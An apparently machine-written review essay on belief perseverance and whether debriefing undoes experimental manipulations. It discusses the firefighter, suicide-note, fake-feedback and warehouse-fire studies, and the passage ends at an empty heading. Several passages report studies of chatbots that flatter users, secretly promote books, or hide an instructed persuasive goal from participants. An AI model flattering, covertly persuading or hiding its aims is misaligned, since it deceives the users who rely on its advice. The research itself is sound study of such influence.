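# Do Induced Beliefs and Preferences Survive Disclosure of the Manipulation?

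## What would it mean for disclosure to undo a manipulation?

People can pick up beliefs and likings from influences they do not notice or do not see through, such as invented test results, false news reports, pleasant pictures beside a product, or a chatbot instructed to favour one side. Disclosure means telling a person that something has influenced, or is about to influence, a belief (about what is the case) or an attitude (a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something), and how. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether disclosure removes the influence, at first because they had deceived their own volunteers and owed them an explanation. Many researchers assume that the explanation works. *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 346 articles on studies that exposed participants to misinformation.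 Fewer than 30% reported giving participants any explanation afterwards, and almost none had checked its effect. Greene and colleagues use an older phrase, "magical undoing", for the assumption that the explanation works.

In a hypothetical experiment, Anna signs up for what she believes is a memory study. A screen shows her the logo of an unfamiliar tea twenty times, always beside a photograph of puppies or a sunny beach, and the logo of a second tea beside photographs of mould and litter. Afterwards she likes the first tea better. The experimenter then explains the whole procedure and adds that a coin toss decided which logo appeared with the pleasant photographs. Anna believes the explanation, but when she looks at the logos again, she still likes the first one better, and she takes a free sample of that tea on her way out.

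Whether the disclosure failed depends on what it was supposed to change. Anna now believes that the pictures influenced her, which she did not believe before. Suppose the pictures had also led her to think that the first tea was better quality, and she has since dropped this idea. Which tea she likes and which she picks up from the table are separate matters, and neither has changed.

In real experiments too, disclosure can change some of these things but not others. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) concerns chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them. Labels describing this behaviour and its effects changed how people saw the chatbot, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. The labels would have seemed to work if the study had measured only people's opinions of the chatbot.

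People can just as easily give up a false belief but keep the liking it produced. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, taught students who knew no Chinese the supposed meanings of twenty Chinese characters, half pleasant (peace, beauty) and half unpleasant (disease, hypocrisy). When the students then saw the characters in pairs, they preferred the "pleasant" one 73.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They then learned that those meanings were wrong and studied new, neutral ones, but still preferred the formerly pleasant characters 59.6% of the time. In another version, the students could check the true meanings in a published guide to Chinese. When later asked what each character meant, they chose a synonym of the true meaning 84% of the time, but they still preferred the formerly pleasant characters 59.5% of the time. Each version had only about twenty students,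 though the preference reappeared in all three that used neutral corrections.

Behaviour has to be measured separately. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 e-book readers chose a book, some with help from a chatbot that was secretly promoting certain titles. The readers could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and they were offered the same choice again after learning about the promotion.

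### Three groups and one fraction

To measure how much of a manipulation's effect survives disclosure, an experimenter needs three randomly assigned groups. The control group (C) is not exposed to the manipulation. The second group (M) is exposed to it but not told about it. The third group (D) is exposed to it and then receives the disclosure. All three groups answer the same questions at the same time.

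A comparison of M with D shows whether disclosure did anything, but not whether it did enough. A comparison of D with C shows whether anything is left, but not how much there was to begin with. The persistence share is the part of the manipulation's average effect that remains after disclosure, and it needs all three groups:

persistence share = (D − C) / (M − C)

The letters now stand for each group's average score. Suppose people rate Anna's tea from 0 to 10, and the averages are C = 4, M = 6 and D = 5. The pictures added two points and one remains after the explanation, so the share is (5 − 4) / (6 − 4), or 50%. The share is 0% if disclosure completely reverses the effect and 100% if it changes nothing. It can also fall outside that range. If D were 3, the share would be −50%, because the people who got the explanation would like the tea less than people who never saw the pictures. Psychologists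 call this overcorrection.

The share is an average, so a figure of 50% could mean that everyone kept half of the added liking, or that half of the participants kept all of it and the rest kept none.

Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) provide a real example in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. They showed some participants misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and showed others harmless content. Compared with the harmless-content group, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who had seen the misinformation but had not yet been told it was false, and 8.4 points higher among those who had been told. The persistence share is therefore 8.4 / 14.3, or about 59%. This estimate is imprecise, because the 5.9-point difference between the two misinformation groups had a standard error of 3.6 points and was not statistically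 significant. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 13 points. The misinformation still had an effect after the explanation, but the explanation may have removed nearly all of the original effect or none of it.

Not every study with three groups reports a share. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) wrote social media posts about invented politicians. Some politicians were accused of misconduct, some were accused and then had the accusation refuted, and some were never accused. The main result is the gap between the last two groups, D − C. Participants rated politicians with refuted accusations lower than politicians who were never accused, and chose them less often in mock votes, so some damage remained after the refutation. Calculating the fraction of the damage that the refutation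 repaired would also require the results for politicians whose accusations were not refuted.

### When the fraction misleads

The share is a ratio, so it is unreliable when M − C is small. With C = 4.0, M = 4.1 and D = 4.2, it comes to 200%, which would mean that disclosure doubled the effect but is probably noise. Clayton and colleagues had this problem with their second set of materials, on election fraud. The false claims had no reliable effect in the full sample, so the share would not have measured how well the explanation worked.

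The book experiment has a less obvious version of the same problem. The chatbot strongly affected which book people chose, but people who had met the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the explanation, the proportion keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuaded groups. This fall can't be read as a small reversal of the large effect on choice, because the manipulation hadn't changed the keeping rate and so there is no M − C to compare the fall with. To measure a reversal of the effect on choice, Salvi and colleagues would have had to let people choose a different book.

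A missing group causes other errors. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed students a video of a theft and then asked questions, some of which contained false details. Their first study compared students who got the false details and an explanation with students who got neither. The false details still had an effect after five days, but without a misled group that heard no explanation, the study could not show how much the explanation had reduced that effect. The second study added that group. Some earlier experiments on deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did or said, have the opposite gap, with M and D but no C. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, criticise these experiments for comparing viewers who knew that a video was fake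 with viewers who did not, and including nobody whose video lacked the damaging content.

Timing matters because effects also fade by themselves. In the second study by Greenspan and Loftus, one leading question falsely implied that a woman's jacket was red. The link between getting this question and later answering "red" had a strength of 0.27 in the first session, on a scale where 0 means no link. About a week later it was 0.19 among students who had heard no explanation and 0.17 among those who had heard the usual one. Anyone who set the second group's 0.17 against the original 0.27 would credit the explanation with a decline that mostly happened without it. (The false detail about the stolen object did not fade in this way, so one cannot just assume a standard rate of forgetting.)

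Persuasion experiments often use each participant's answer before the conversation as a stand-in for C. This is reasonable over a few minutes, when attitudes would hardly have drifted, but less so over weeks. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured agreement with economic misconceptions before and after a chat with ChatGPT. Agreement fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no notice about the model, and by 0.86 among people who had first read a strong notice that it was biased against their party. The notice therefore cut the effect by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), which gives a persistence share of 72%, give or take 12 points. This narrow interval makes the estimate far more informative than the 59% for vaccine misinformation.

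Participants may also answer as they think the experimenter wants. Clayton and colleagues went on to test a stronger explanation, after which participants had to click a button affirming that they knew the information was false. Accuracy rose by more than two points on a seven-point scale. Participants may well have felt obliged to answer in line with what they had just affirmed, and Clayton and colleagues leave open how sincere or lasting the changes were. If some were insincere, the share of the effect that survives disclosure is higher than the measured share.

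There can also be error in the opposite direction, because people who have said once that they prefer a character may repeat the answer to seem consistent. Sherman and Kim checked for this by leaving out the first round of preferences, and participants still preferred the formerly pleasant characters, 57.5% to 42.5%. Clark and Lewandowsky raise a different worry about their own study, in which participants judged a fictional man in a fictional scandal. Some participants may have treated the fake video as a clue in the story.

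### Before or after

A warning is a disclosure given before exposure to the influence, and a debriefing is one that experimenters give afterward. The persistence share can be computed for either, with D standing for people who got the warning or the debriefing. With a warning, it measures how much of the influence's usual effect still occurs, whereas with a debriefing it measures how much of an existing effect remains.

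People who are warned beforehand can argue against the message from the first sentence or decline to take it seriously. The effect may never form, so the experimenter is measuring prevention. Reversal is different because people who are debriefed afterward already have the belief or liking, have perhaps drawn further conclusions from it, and must now find and remove what came from the manipulation. Greenspan and Loftus describe debriefing as a kind of "postwarning" and note that earlier research on eyewitness memory generally found warnings more effective before the false information than after it. Averaging both kinds of study would therefore tend to make reversal look easier than it is, especially if many of the studies used warnings.

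Salvi and colleagues tested both an advance warning and a later debriefing in one experiment. With the persuasive chatbot and no warning, 61.2% of participants chose a promoted book. With a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels throughout, 55.5% did, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The debriefing at the end then lowered the share who kept their chosen book by about five points, whether or not they had been warned. Adding or averaging the two drops would be a mistake, because the first concerns resistance to a sales pitch and the second concerns willingness to give up a book already chosen.

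### What the person learns

Disclosures also differ in content. The most direct kind identifies a piece of information as false. When it corrects an earlier report, it is called a retraction, and it removes whatever support that report gave.

Telling people that a source is biased is weaker than telling them it is wrong, because a biased source can still be right and have good arguments. In their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed the chatbot to stay truthful while arguing for the view that most academic economists hold. Participants who read that it was biased and changed their minds anyway may have judged the arguments on their merits, so the 72% that survived doesn't clearly show that the notice failed.

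An AI label identifies content as machine-made but doesn't indicate whether it is true or what anyone wanted to achieve with it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared such a label with a notice that also disclosed purpose, using a chatbot that argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults. Attitudes moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, and 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. All the notices came before the conversation, so the study tested whether disclosure prevents persuasion, not whether it reverses it. The result still matters for laws that require AI labels, since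 those laws often don't require disclosure of purpose.

Labels can even mislead people who take them as judgments about whether a claim is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the false claims those images illustrated. Participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more receptive to false claims with human-made images.

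Anna learned what caused her to like the tea, which fits none of these descriptions. The experimenter did not say that anything about the tea was false or that the tea company was biased.

### What the person ought to do about it

For beliefs, the standard is often clear. Clark and Lewandowsky write that people should discount a video they know is a deepfake, at least on factual matters, because it has no evidential connection to reality. If the video was a person's only reason to think an official took a bribe, the belief should return to where it stood before, and the right persistence share is zero. But a person who has since found bank records that point to the bribe may reasonably keep believing in it.

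Anna never took the puppies as evidence about the tea, so she has no premise to give up. Every liking for a tea has some cause, and having drunk it in one's grandmother's kitchen is hardly better evidence of its quality than a photograph of a puppy. Sherman and Kim build on a similar distinction by the psychologist Robert Zajonc. Beliefs can be true or false, while feelings are positive or negative, and a feeling does not seem mistaken to the person who has it. Anna may try to discount the photographs because she dislikes being steered by them. But that reason concerns how she wants to form her tastes, which raises the philosophical question of when a preference is a person's own.

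Many attitudes fall in between because they rest on beliefs. A voter who dislikes a candidate because of a reported bribe loses the reason for that dislike when the report turns out to be false. Thorson (2013), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes even when people fully believed the correction. If the bribe was the voter's whole reason, any remaining dislike is a mistake by the voter's own standards. The same persistence share for Anna's tea would show that her liking is durable, but showing that she ought to lose it would take a further argument.

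## Do people change their minds when told that feedback about them was invented?

Someone who does well on a test has a reason to think they are good at whatever it measures. If the experimenter then admits to making up the score, that reason is gone, and the belief should return to where it stood before the test. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, point out that such a clear standard is rare. New evidence usually calls for some change of mind, but nobody can say exactly how much, so it is hard to show that someone has changed too little. When all the evidence for a belief turns out to be fictitious, most people would agree on how much the belief should change. Invented test scores are therefore a convenient way to study belief perseverance, which means holding on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

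### The suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. Participants tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, a task the experimenters presented as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. Few people have tried anything like it, so participants had little to judge their performance by except the experimenter's feedback, which was unrelated to their answers. According to Greenspan and Loftus's summary, the experimenters told participants at random that they had done better than the average student, worse, or about the same.

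The participants in the first experiment were 60 female high school students. In an outcome debriefing, the experimenters explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and handed them out at random. According to Anderson and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier study, participants understood and accepted this. But the invented score strongly influenced how well they expected to do on the task in future and how they rated their ability.

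The second experiment, with 144 female undergraduates, added observers, who watched other women ("actors") do the task and overheard both the feedback and the debriefing. After an outcome debriefing, both actors and observers kept much of their first impression of how well the actor had done and how able she was. Ross and colleagues also tried a process debriefing, in which the experimenter discussed how an impression can outlast the evidence for it. This was generally enough to remove the actors' mistaken views of themselves.

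Some of that success may come from participants giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. A woman who has just heard that people foolishly cling to false scores knows she would look foolish if she said she still believed hers.

The observers are important because they had nothing at stake. If only actors had kept the false belief, wounded pride or pleasure at an unexpected success could explain it. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, describes a later comparison by Guenther and Alicke. Actors and observers held on to discredited praise equally, but observers held on to a discredited failure more than actors did. So wanting to think well of oneself seems to help people let go of a bad score. It can't explain why actors still partly believed the bad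 score, since it would have led them to drop that belief completely.

### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Ross and colleagues thought that beliefs based on invented feedback survive the debriefing because people have already tried to make sense of their score. Suppose a woman is told that she is excellent at spotting real suicide notes. She remembers that friends often confide in her, and that she once noticed a classmate was depressed before anyone else did. Both memories are true, so she still has reason to think she is perceptive after the experimenter withdraws the score. If she had been told that she failed, she would have looked for and found memories that fit that score instead.

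Anderson and colleagues tested this idea on a question unrelated to the participants themselves, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. In the first experiment, most of the 70 Stanford undergraduates read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. In half of the booklets the successful firefighter preferred the risky choices, and in the other half the unsuccessful one did. The students then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found.

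Two thirds of these students then read a debriefing. They learned that the experimenters had chosen at random which relationship to show them, had invented information to produce it, and did not know the true relationship. The other third read no debriefing, and a separate control group of ten never saw the firefighters. Everyone then estimated, among other things, how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would choose the risky option.

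The control group expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 25.5 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Among students who had read about a successful risk-taker, the difference was 51.8 points without a debriefing and 36.0 with one. Among those who had read about an unsuccessful risk-taker, it was −14.2 without a debriefing and −1.3 with one. The persistence share (the part of the effect that remains after disclosure) is therefore 40% for the first group and 68% for the second. The gap between the two groups was 66.0 points without a debriefing and 37.3 with one, a persistence share of 57%. The same calculation gives 71% on each of the other two measures, which asked for predictions about new trainees and new dilemmas.

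Anderson and colleagues wrote that the students' theories "survived virtually intact", which is too strong. The reduction after debriefing wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten or twenty students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of a third or more. The results do clearly show that much of the students' belief in the theories remained.

A second experiment, with 60 students, varied whether people explained the relationship before the debriefing. This time, people were told in the debriefing that everything about the two firefighters was fictitious. The table shows the difference in beliefs between people given one booklet and people given the other, so a larger number means a stronger effect.

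| Gap between the two booklets | No debriefing, no written explanation | Debriefing after a written explanation | Debriefing, no written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by firefighters in general (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Predictions for new trainees (largest possible gap 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky choices on new dilemmas (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |

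Writing a page of explanation about firemen a few minutes before the debriefing made the debriefing much less effective. Students who had written one kept between 67% and 84% of the effect, depending on the measure, compared with between 15% and 48% for students who had not.

However, no group wrote an explanation and then went without a debriefing. Writing may have strengthened the initial belief, in which case the figures of 67% to 84% come from comparing these students with too weak a starting point. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because everyone who saw the firefighters wrote about them. Its shares are somewhat lower, at 57% to 71%.

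The kind of explanation people wrote also seems to have mattered. Some gave a general reason, such as that a firefighter must be willing to run into a burning building, or that a careful firefighter weighs the danger first. Others just restated that the better firefighter in the booklet had taken more risks. Only a general reason can still support the belief once the booklet is discredited. In the first experiment, students who gave general reasons held on to their beliefs more after the debriefing. The correlation in the second experiment was in the same direction but weaker, and it was not statistically significant.

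Miketta describes similar evidence from invented test scores. Fleming and Arrowood (1979) had some participants count backwards from 200 in threes between receiving a false score and learning that it was invented. These participants had little chance to think about their score, and they kept less of the false belief than the others did. People who gave more reasons for their score kept more of the belief.

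More reasons don't always have this effect, though. Nestler (2010) found that asking for a few explanations made a discredited belief persist, whereas asking for many could remove the persistence, perhaps because struggling to think of more reasons makes the conclusion seem doubtful. Carroll (1978) found that imagining an outcome had as much effect as explaining it. Debriefing may therefore leave behind something looser than a causal explanation, perhaps just the ease with which the outcome comes to mind.

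Each of these students may have had a sensible argument and still been wrong to trust it so much, having looked for arguments on only one side. Anderson and colleagues concede that a fictitious case can draw attention to a real mechanism, or remind people of genuine evidence they had neglected. A student who had never considered that firefighting demands boldness now has a reason to think so that doesn't depend on the booklet. But the student received that booklet by chance, and the other one would have made caution seem just as obviously necessary. Risk-taking can't be both better and worse for firefighters than the students originally thought.

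### Denial as a tag

Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985), in *The Transparency of Denial*, proposed a different account, which doesn't depend on people explaining the feedback. To understand the statement "you did not really do well", a person has to think of having done well and then mark that thought as false. On this view, the mind stores the denial as a tag on the original idea. The tag can be lost, or the person can fail to consult it, and the idea then has the same influence as if nobody had denied it.

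The two accounts lead to different predictions about people who know in advance that their feedback will be false. On the explanation account, the feedback should hardly affect them, because they have no success or failure to explain. But they still have to take in the idea and tag it as false, so on the tag account they should be as vulnerable as anyone else.

Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told some students before the task that the feedback would be false, and told others only afterward. In both groups, students who had done the task themselves later gave higher estimates of how many answers they had got right after "success" feedback than after "failure" feedback, so the feedback influenced even those who had known beforehand that it was false.

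That is hard to reconcile with the explanation account, at least for estimates of the score. Its defenders could reply that people also explain results they know to be hypothetical, and Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explaining a merely possible event made it seem more likely. But students who have just heard that a number is meaningless have little reason to explain it.

Ratings of ability, by contrast, followed the feedback only among students who learned afterwards that it was invented. The explanation account predicts this, because only those students had believed for a time that they were good or bad at the task and could have wondered why. The tag account gives no special role to a period of belief, so it would need some further reason why the tag held for one question and failed for the other.

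Perhaps the two questions call for different kinds of thinking. Someone who has to estimate a number with no idea of the right answer may start from the last relevant number they heard and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can happen even when the person knows the number is arbitrary. Judging whether one is perceptive, by contrast, draws on reasons and memories, which take time to gather. If so, the estimates are weak evidence of whether the students still believed the feedback, and the ability ratings better reflect what they thought of themselves.

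This study alone is not enough to calculate a persistence share. Every student knew by the end that the feedback was false, so the study did not measure the gap among people who still believed it. The false feedback still affected the estimates after either disclosure, but each disclosure may have removed most of that effect or hardly any of it.

### When the test itself is fake

After an outcome debriefing, a woman knows that her score came from a random list but still believes she took a real test of social sensitivity. She may keep wondering how well she did, with the invented score as her only clue.

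McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007), in *The perseverance effect in the debriefing paradigm*, repeated the experiment with the suicide notes and, Miketta reports, got much the same results as Ross and colleagues. The outcome debriefing was ineffective and the process debriefing worked better. They also tested what they called a revised outcome debriefing, in which they told participants that the feedback was false and that the test itself was bogus and measured no ability. This removed the effect of the feedback better than the process debriefing did. It was also the only version that stopped participants from brooding about their performance after the study.

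The result suggests that a disclosure is more effective when it leaves the person less to work out. In a process debriefing, people have to notice a bias in their own thinking and correct for it, which takes effort and may go wrong. Once they know that the test measured nothing, they have no real score to guess at. Memory experiments, in which the debriefing can settle whether an event took place, also suggest this. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), the share of participants who believed in a false event fell from 52% to 6.8% immediately after debriefing.

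Miketta mentions an objection to the idea that the old score acts as an anchor. People usually rely more on anchors when they are distracted, yet the participants who counted backwards in Fleming and Arrowood's experiment kept less of the false belief. But they counted before the experimenter withdrew the feedback, whereas an anchor has its effect later, when people make their estimate. The experiment shows that thinking about a score helps the belief persist, which is also compatible with anchoring.

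### Feedback that hurts

Few people's self-respect depends on how well they judge suicide notes. Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, tested whether debriefing also works after feedback about things people care about, such as their intelligence and whether others find them attractive and likeable. They ran six studies and used the revised outcome debriefing that had worked so well for McFarland, Cheam and Buehler.

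In the first study, which Miketta's thesis describes in detail, university students took what they thought was an IQ test that predicted academic success. They had four minutes to solve twelve word puzzles, which were so hard that the students solved 1.25 on average. The experimenter marked the answers with a red pen, expressed surprise at how few were right, and left each student with a fake journal article that gave the normal score as 7.2. A control group tried easier puzzles, heard nothing about intelligence and received no score.

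Some students read the debriefing before answering questions about themselves, and others read it afterwards. It explained that the test was not a real IQ test, that the normal score was false, and that they had been randomly assigned very difficult puzzles. Students had to tick a box confirming that they understood. Among those who hadn't yet read it, students given the difficult puzzles rated their confidence in their own performance at 3.16 on a five-point scale, against 3.54 in the control group. Among those who had read it, the ratings were 3.19 and 3.60. The persistence share is 108% for confidence, 104% for mood and 109% for how students compared themselves with their peers. With 89 students in the analysis, the excess over 100% is best treated as noise, but there is no sign that the debriefing helped.

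Unlike the women in the suicide-note experiments, these students really had done badly. They had spent four minutes on puzzles they could not solve, while the control group solved about nine out of twelve. In a debriefing, experimenters can withdraw the claims that the puzzles measure intelligence and that others do better, but the students have still failed to solve them. A student might reasonably feel a little less clever after that, even knowing that the puzzles were hard.

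This objection is weaker against the studies on likeability. In one of them, students recorded a short video introducing themselves for what they thought was a study of online dating. They were then told that two other participants had rated them as not particularly likeable or attractive, but these participants did not exist. The students had not failed at any task, and the debriefing discredited the entire judgment. Still, those who had received the bad ratings felt worse than others after reading the debriefing.

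Across all six studies, neither written nor in-person debriefings eliminated the effects, nor did an additional essay meant to restore the writer's sense of worth. A long, thorough personal conversation, which Miketta and Friese tried in the sixth study, reduced the harm most. Some emotional effects were still measurable two weeks or more later.

When Miketta and Friese combined the studies, the results were less discouraging than those of the first study, because every kind of debriefing had reduced the effects at least somewhat. Small experiments often miss a partial improvement, so several in a row can give the impression that nothing works. The debriefings seem to have helped, but not enough to undo the effects fully before participants went home.

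*When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) tested the same kind of debriefing on exclusion. In the first study, 85 students played a computer game in which three players throw a ball to one another. A program controlled the other two players, who stopped throwing the ball to half of the students after two catches. On a five-point scale, excluded students rated their positive mood 0.46 points lower than included students did. Among students who had first read that there were no other players and that chance had decided who got the ball, the difference was 0.38 points. This means 83% of the effect on positive mood remained after the debriefing. For negative mood, 70% remained. The differences between students who had and hadn't read the debriefing were too small to be reliable. A second study with 92 students again found effects on mood that the debriefing did not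 remove.

People can accept that the game was fake and still feel low for a while, so this outcome does not show that they disbelieved the explanation. Miketta and Friese mention earlier work in which exclusion hurt about as much when people knew from the start that they were playing with a computer. The debriefing studies therefore show that debriefing has a limited effect on well-being. They are weaker evidence about whether people go on believing they are stupid, unattractive or disliked, although the students' comparisons of themselves with their peers suggest that some of these beliefs persist too.

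Neither the suicide-note nor the firefighter experiments seem to have had a registered replication (a repeat whose plan the researchers fix publicly before collecting data). McFarland, Cheam and Buehler did successfully repeat the suicide-note experiments, and researchers have found the same general pattern with other materials, including news reports that a newspaper later retracts. But the most quoted figures on discredited beliefs come from small groups of American students, many of them studied in the 1970s, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

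### Why believe someone who has just admitted lying?

In these studies, the same experimenter reports a score and later says that the report was a lie. Greenspan and Loftus cite the worry, which goes back to Holmes in 1976, that participants may take the debriefing as preparation for another trick. Miketta adds that people in conversation ordinarily assume others mean what they say, and that someone who admits to one falsehood makes both statements doubtful. A person who thought the two statements equally likely to be true would sensibly keep about half of the original effect. In the first firefighter experiment, 57% of the effect remained, which is not far from half. If distrust explains this result, the students were being careful, and psychologists were wrong to call them irrational.

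Anderson and colleagues tried to rule this out by interviewing everyone at the end. All the students could describe the debriefing correctly, and none said they suspected it was untrue. They thought the relationship they had read about was real and that the fake cases had little to do with it. One student, who had read about a successful risk-taker, warned the experimenters that they would never convince anybody of the opposite. The interviews make widespread suspicion less likely, but people may be reluctant to tell an experimenter that they don't trust him.

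The comparison between students who had written an explanation and those who hadn't is better evidence. Both groups read the same debriefing from the same experimenters, who admitted lying, so they had equal reason to be suspicious. Yet the students who had written an explanation kept considerably more of the belief. Distrust may account for some of the belief that remained in both groups, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

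The revised debriefing used by McFarland, Cheam and Buehler is also some evidence against the objection. The experimenter admitted to more lies than in the ordinary debriefing, since the test was fake as well as the score, yet the revised version worked better. A fuller confession may be more convincing, because an experimenter who was still hiding something would be unlikely to volunteer that the whole test was fake. The result doesn't rule this out.

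In the experiment by Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff, some students were told that the feedback would be false before they received it. Their estimates still followed the false score even though nobody had lied to them at that point, so distrust is a poor explanation of the estimates. The ability ratings followed the feedback only among students who learned of the deception afterwards. These students had both a chance to think of reasons for their score and a reason to doubt the experimenter, and the experiment did not separate these two possible causes.

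Someone other than the experimenter would have to supply the correction to separate them. Sherman and Kim came close to this with the published guide to Chinese, which their students could consult for themselves. But the guide can replace a wrong meaning with the right one, whereas a woman who wants to know how perceptive she really is has no such book to consult.

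## Why do people keep using a report after it is retracted?

A mistaken news report can still affect what people think after it is corrected, even though they have no test score to be proud or ashamed of and the person correcting the report has usually not lied to them. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect. People rely on retracted information in later reasoning even when they remember and accept the retraction. The standard demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert adapted it from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow and used it in the five experiments of *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Two of Johnson and Seifert's earlier conference papers give the story's messages and many of the counts.

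### The warehouse fire

Participants read a booklet with one short message on each page and may not turn back. An alarm call comes from a stationery warehouse, where a fire in the storage hall is out of control. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet off the hall. Police Investigator Lucas then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, intense heat, several explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. Near the end, a second message from Lucas says the closet had been empty. Another message lists the contents of the storage hall, including paper, envelopes and photocopiers.

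Participants then summarise the story, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and fill in a questionnaire. Ten questions ask for facts from the messages. Another ten ask for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Two final questions ask whether the participant noticed any correction or contradiction. A coder who doesn't know which version each person read counts the inferences that fit a closet full of carelessly stored paint and gas.

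In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students one of three versions of the booklet. Students who read from the start that the closet was empty gave an average of 1.3 answers that fitted the paint and gas. Those who read about the paint and gas and saw the retraction much later gave 3.5. A third group, who saw the retraction on the page after the paint and gas, gave 4.0, which was not reliably different from 3.5. More than 90% of the students in each retraction group mentioned the correction somewhere in their answers, and leaving out the few who didn't did not change the pattern.

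The explanation account of belief perseverance holds that a belief survives because people have already built reasons around it. The students who received the immediate retraction had little time to build any. They read about the smoke, the explosions and the fumes only after learning that the closet was empty, so they probably connected the paint with these details after the retraction. Johnson and Seifert concede that they did not record what the students inferred before the retraction.

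Everyone in that experiment who read about the paint also read a retraction, so we can't calculate a persistence share from it. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports an experiment with 61 students that included a group with no retraction. On average, students gave 3.88 answers that fitted the paint and gas without a retraction and 3.40 with one. In a third version, the closet was empty but a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders, and students gave only 1.13 such answers. If this version serves as the control, the persistence share is (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or about 83%.

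The shop version also tests whether people use the paint merely because they have it in mind. When asked, 80% of these students could say what the shop sold, but they rarely used the paint to explain the fire. People seem to need a cause that was in the right place to do the damage.

The students were less clearly wrong to keep using the paint in their answers. Oily smoke and explosions fit paint and gas cylinders much better than they fit envelopes, and no message withdrew the reports of smoke or explosions. A reader with two contradictory messages from the same investigator might reasonably side with the one that matches the physical evidence. With an invented test score, the correct persistence share is zero, but here it may be higher. Only 13% of all the students in this experiment named the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. The story had already offered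 a short circuit as an answer, so this low figure doesn't show that the others had dismissed the paint.

### Supplying another culprit

In a second experiment in the 1993 paper, some of the 81 students read evidence of arson in their booklets after the retraction: firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags near the bales of paper, along with several emptied steel drums. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind.

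| | Paint, no retraction | Paint, then retraction | Paint, then retraction and arson evidence | Arson evidence, paint never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fit paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Inferences that fit arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct mentions of paint or gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone made almost no difference. When students also had evidence of arson, their inferences came close to those of students who had never read about the paint. Researchers often cite this result as a reason to accompany a retraction with an explanation of what did happen.

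The bottom row is less encouraging, because students who had the arson evidence still mentioned the paint or gas about as often as the other students who had read about it. Some of these mentions came from summaries of the story, where a student may have listed the paint only because a message had reported it. But Johnson and Seifert counted only mentions that the student did not contradict, and they conclude that giving another cause does not necessarily remove all of the retracted report's influence.

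The experiment also lacked a group that read about the paint and the arson with no retraction. Petrol-soaked rags are a good explanation of a fierce fire whether or not the closet was empty, so they might have led people to mention the paint less even without a retraction. The fall from 4.14 to 2.60 shows that people use the paint less when they have a rival explanation, but not that the rival explanation made them more willing to accept the retraction.

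Later evidence on the size of this benefit is mixed. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the experiment online, with 20 to 33 people in each group. Among people who wrote their own answers, adding the arson evidence had no clear advantage over the retraction alone. The results leaned towards an advantage among people who instead divided points among a list of possible explanations. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, concludes from a wider set of studies that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. Such an explanation need not name another cause, so an investigator who knows only that the closet was empty can still give one.

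### A gap in the story or a lapse of memory?

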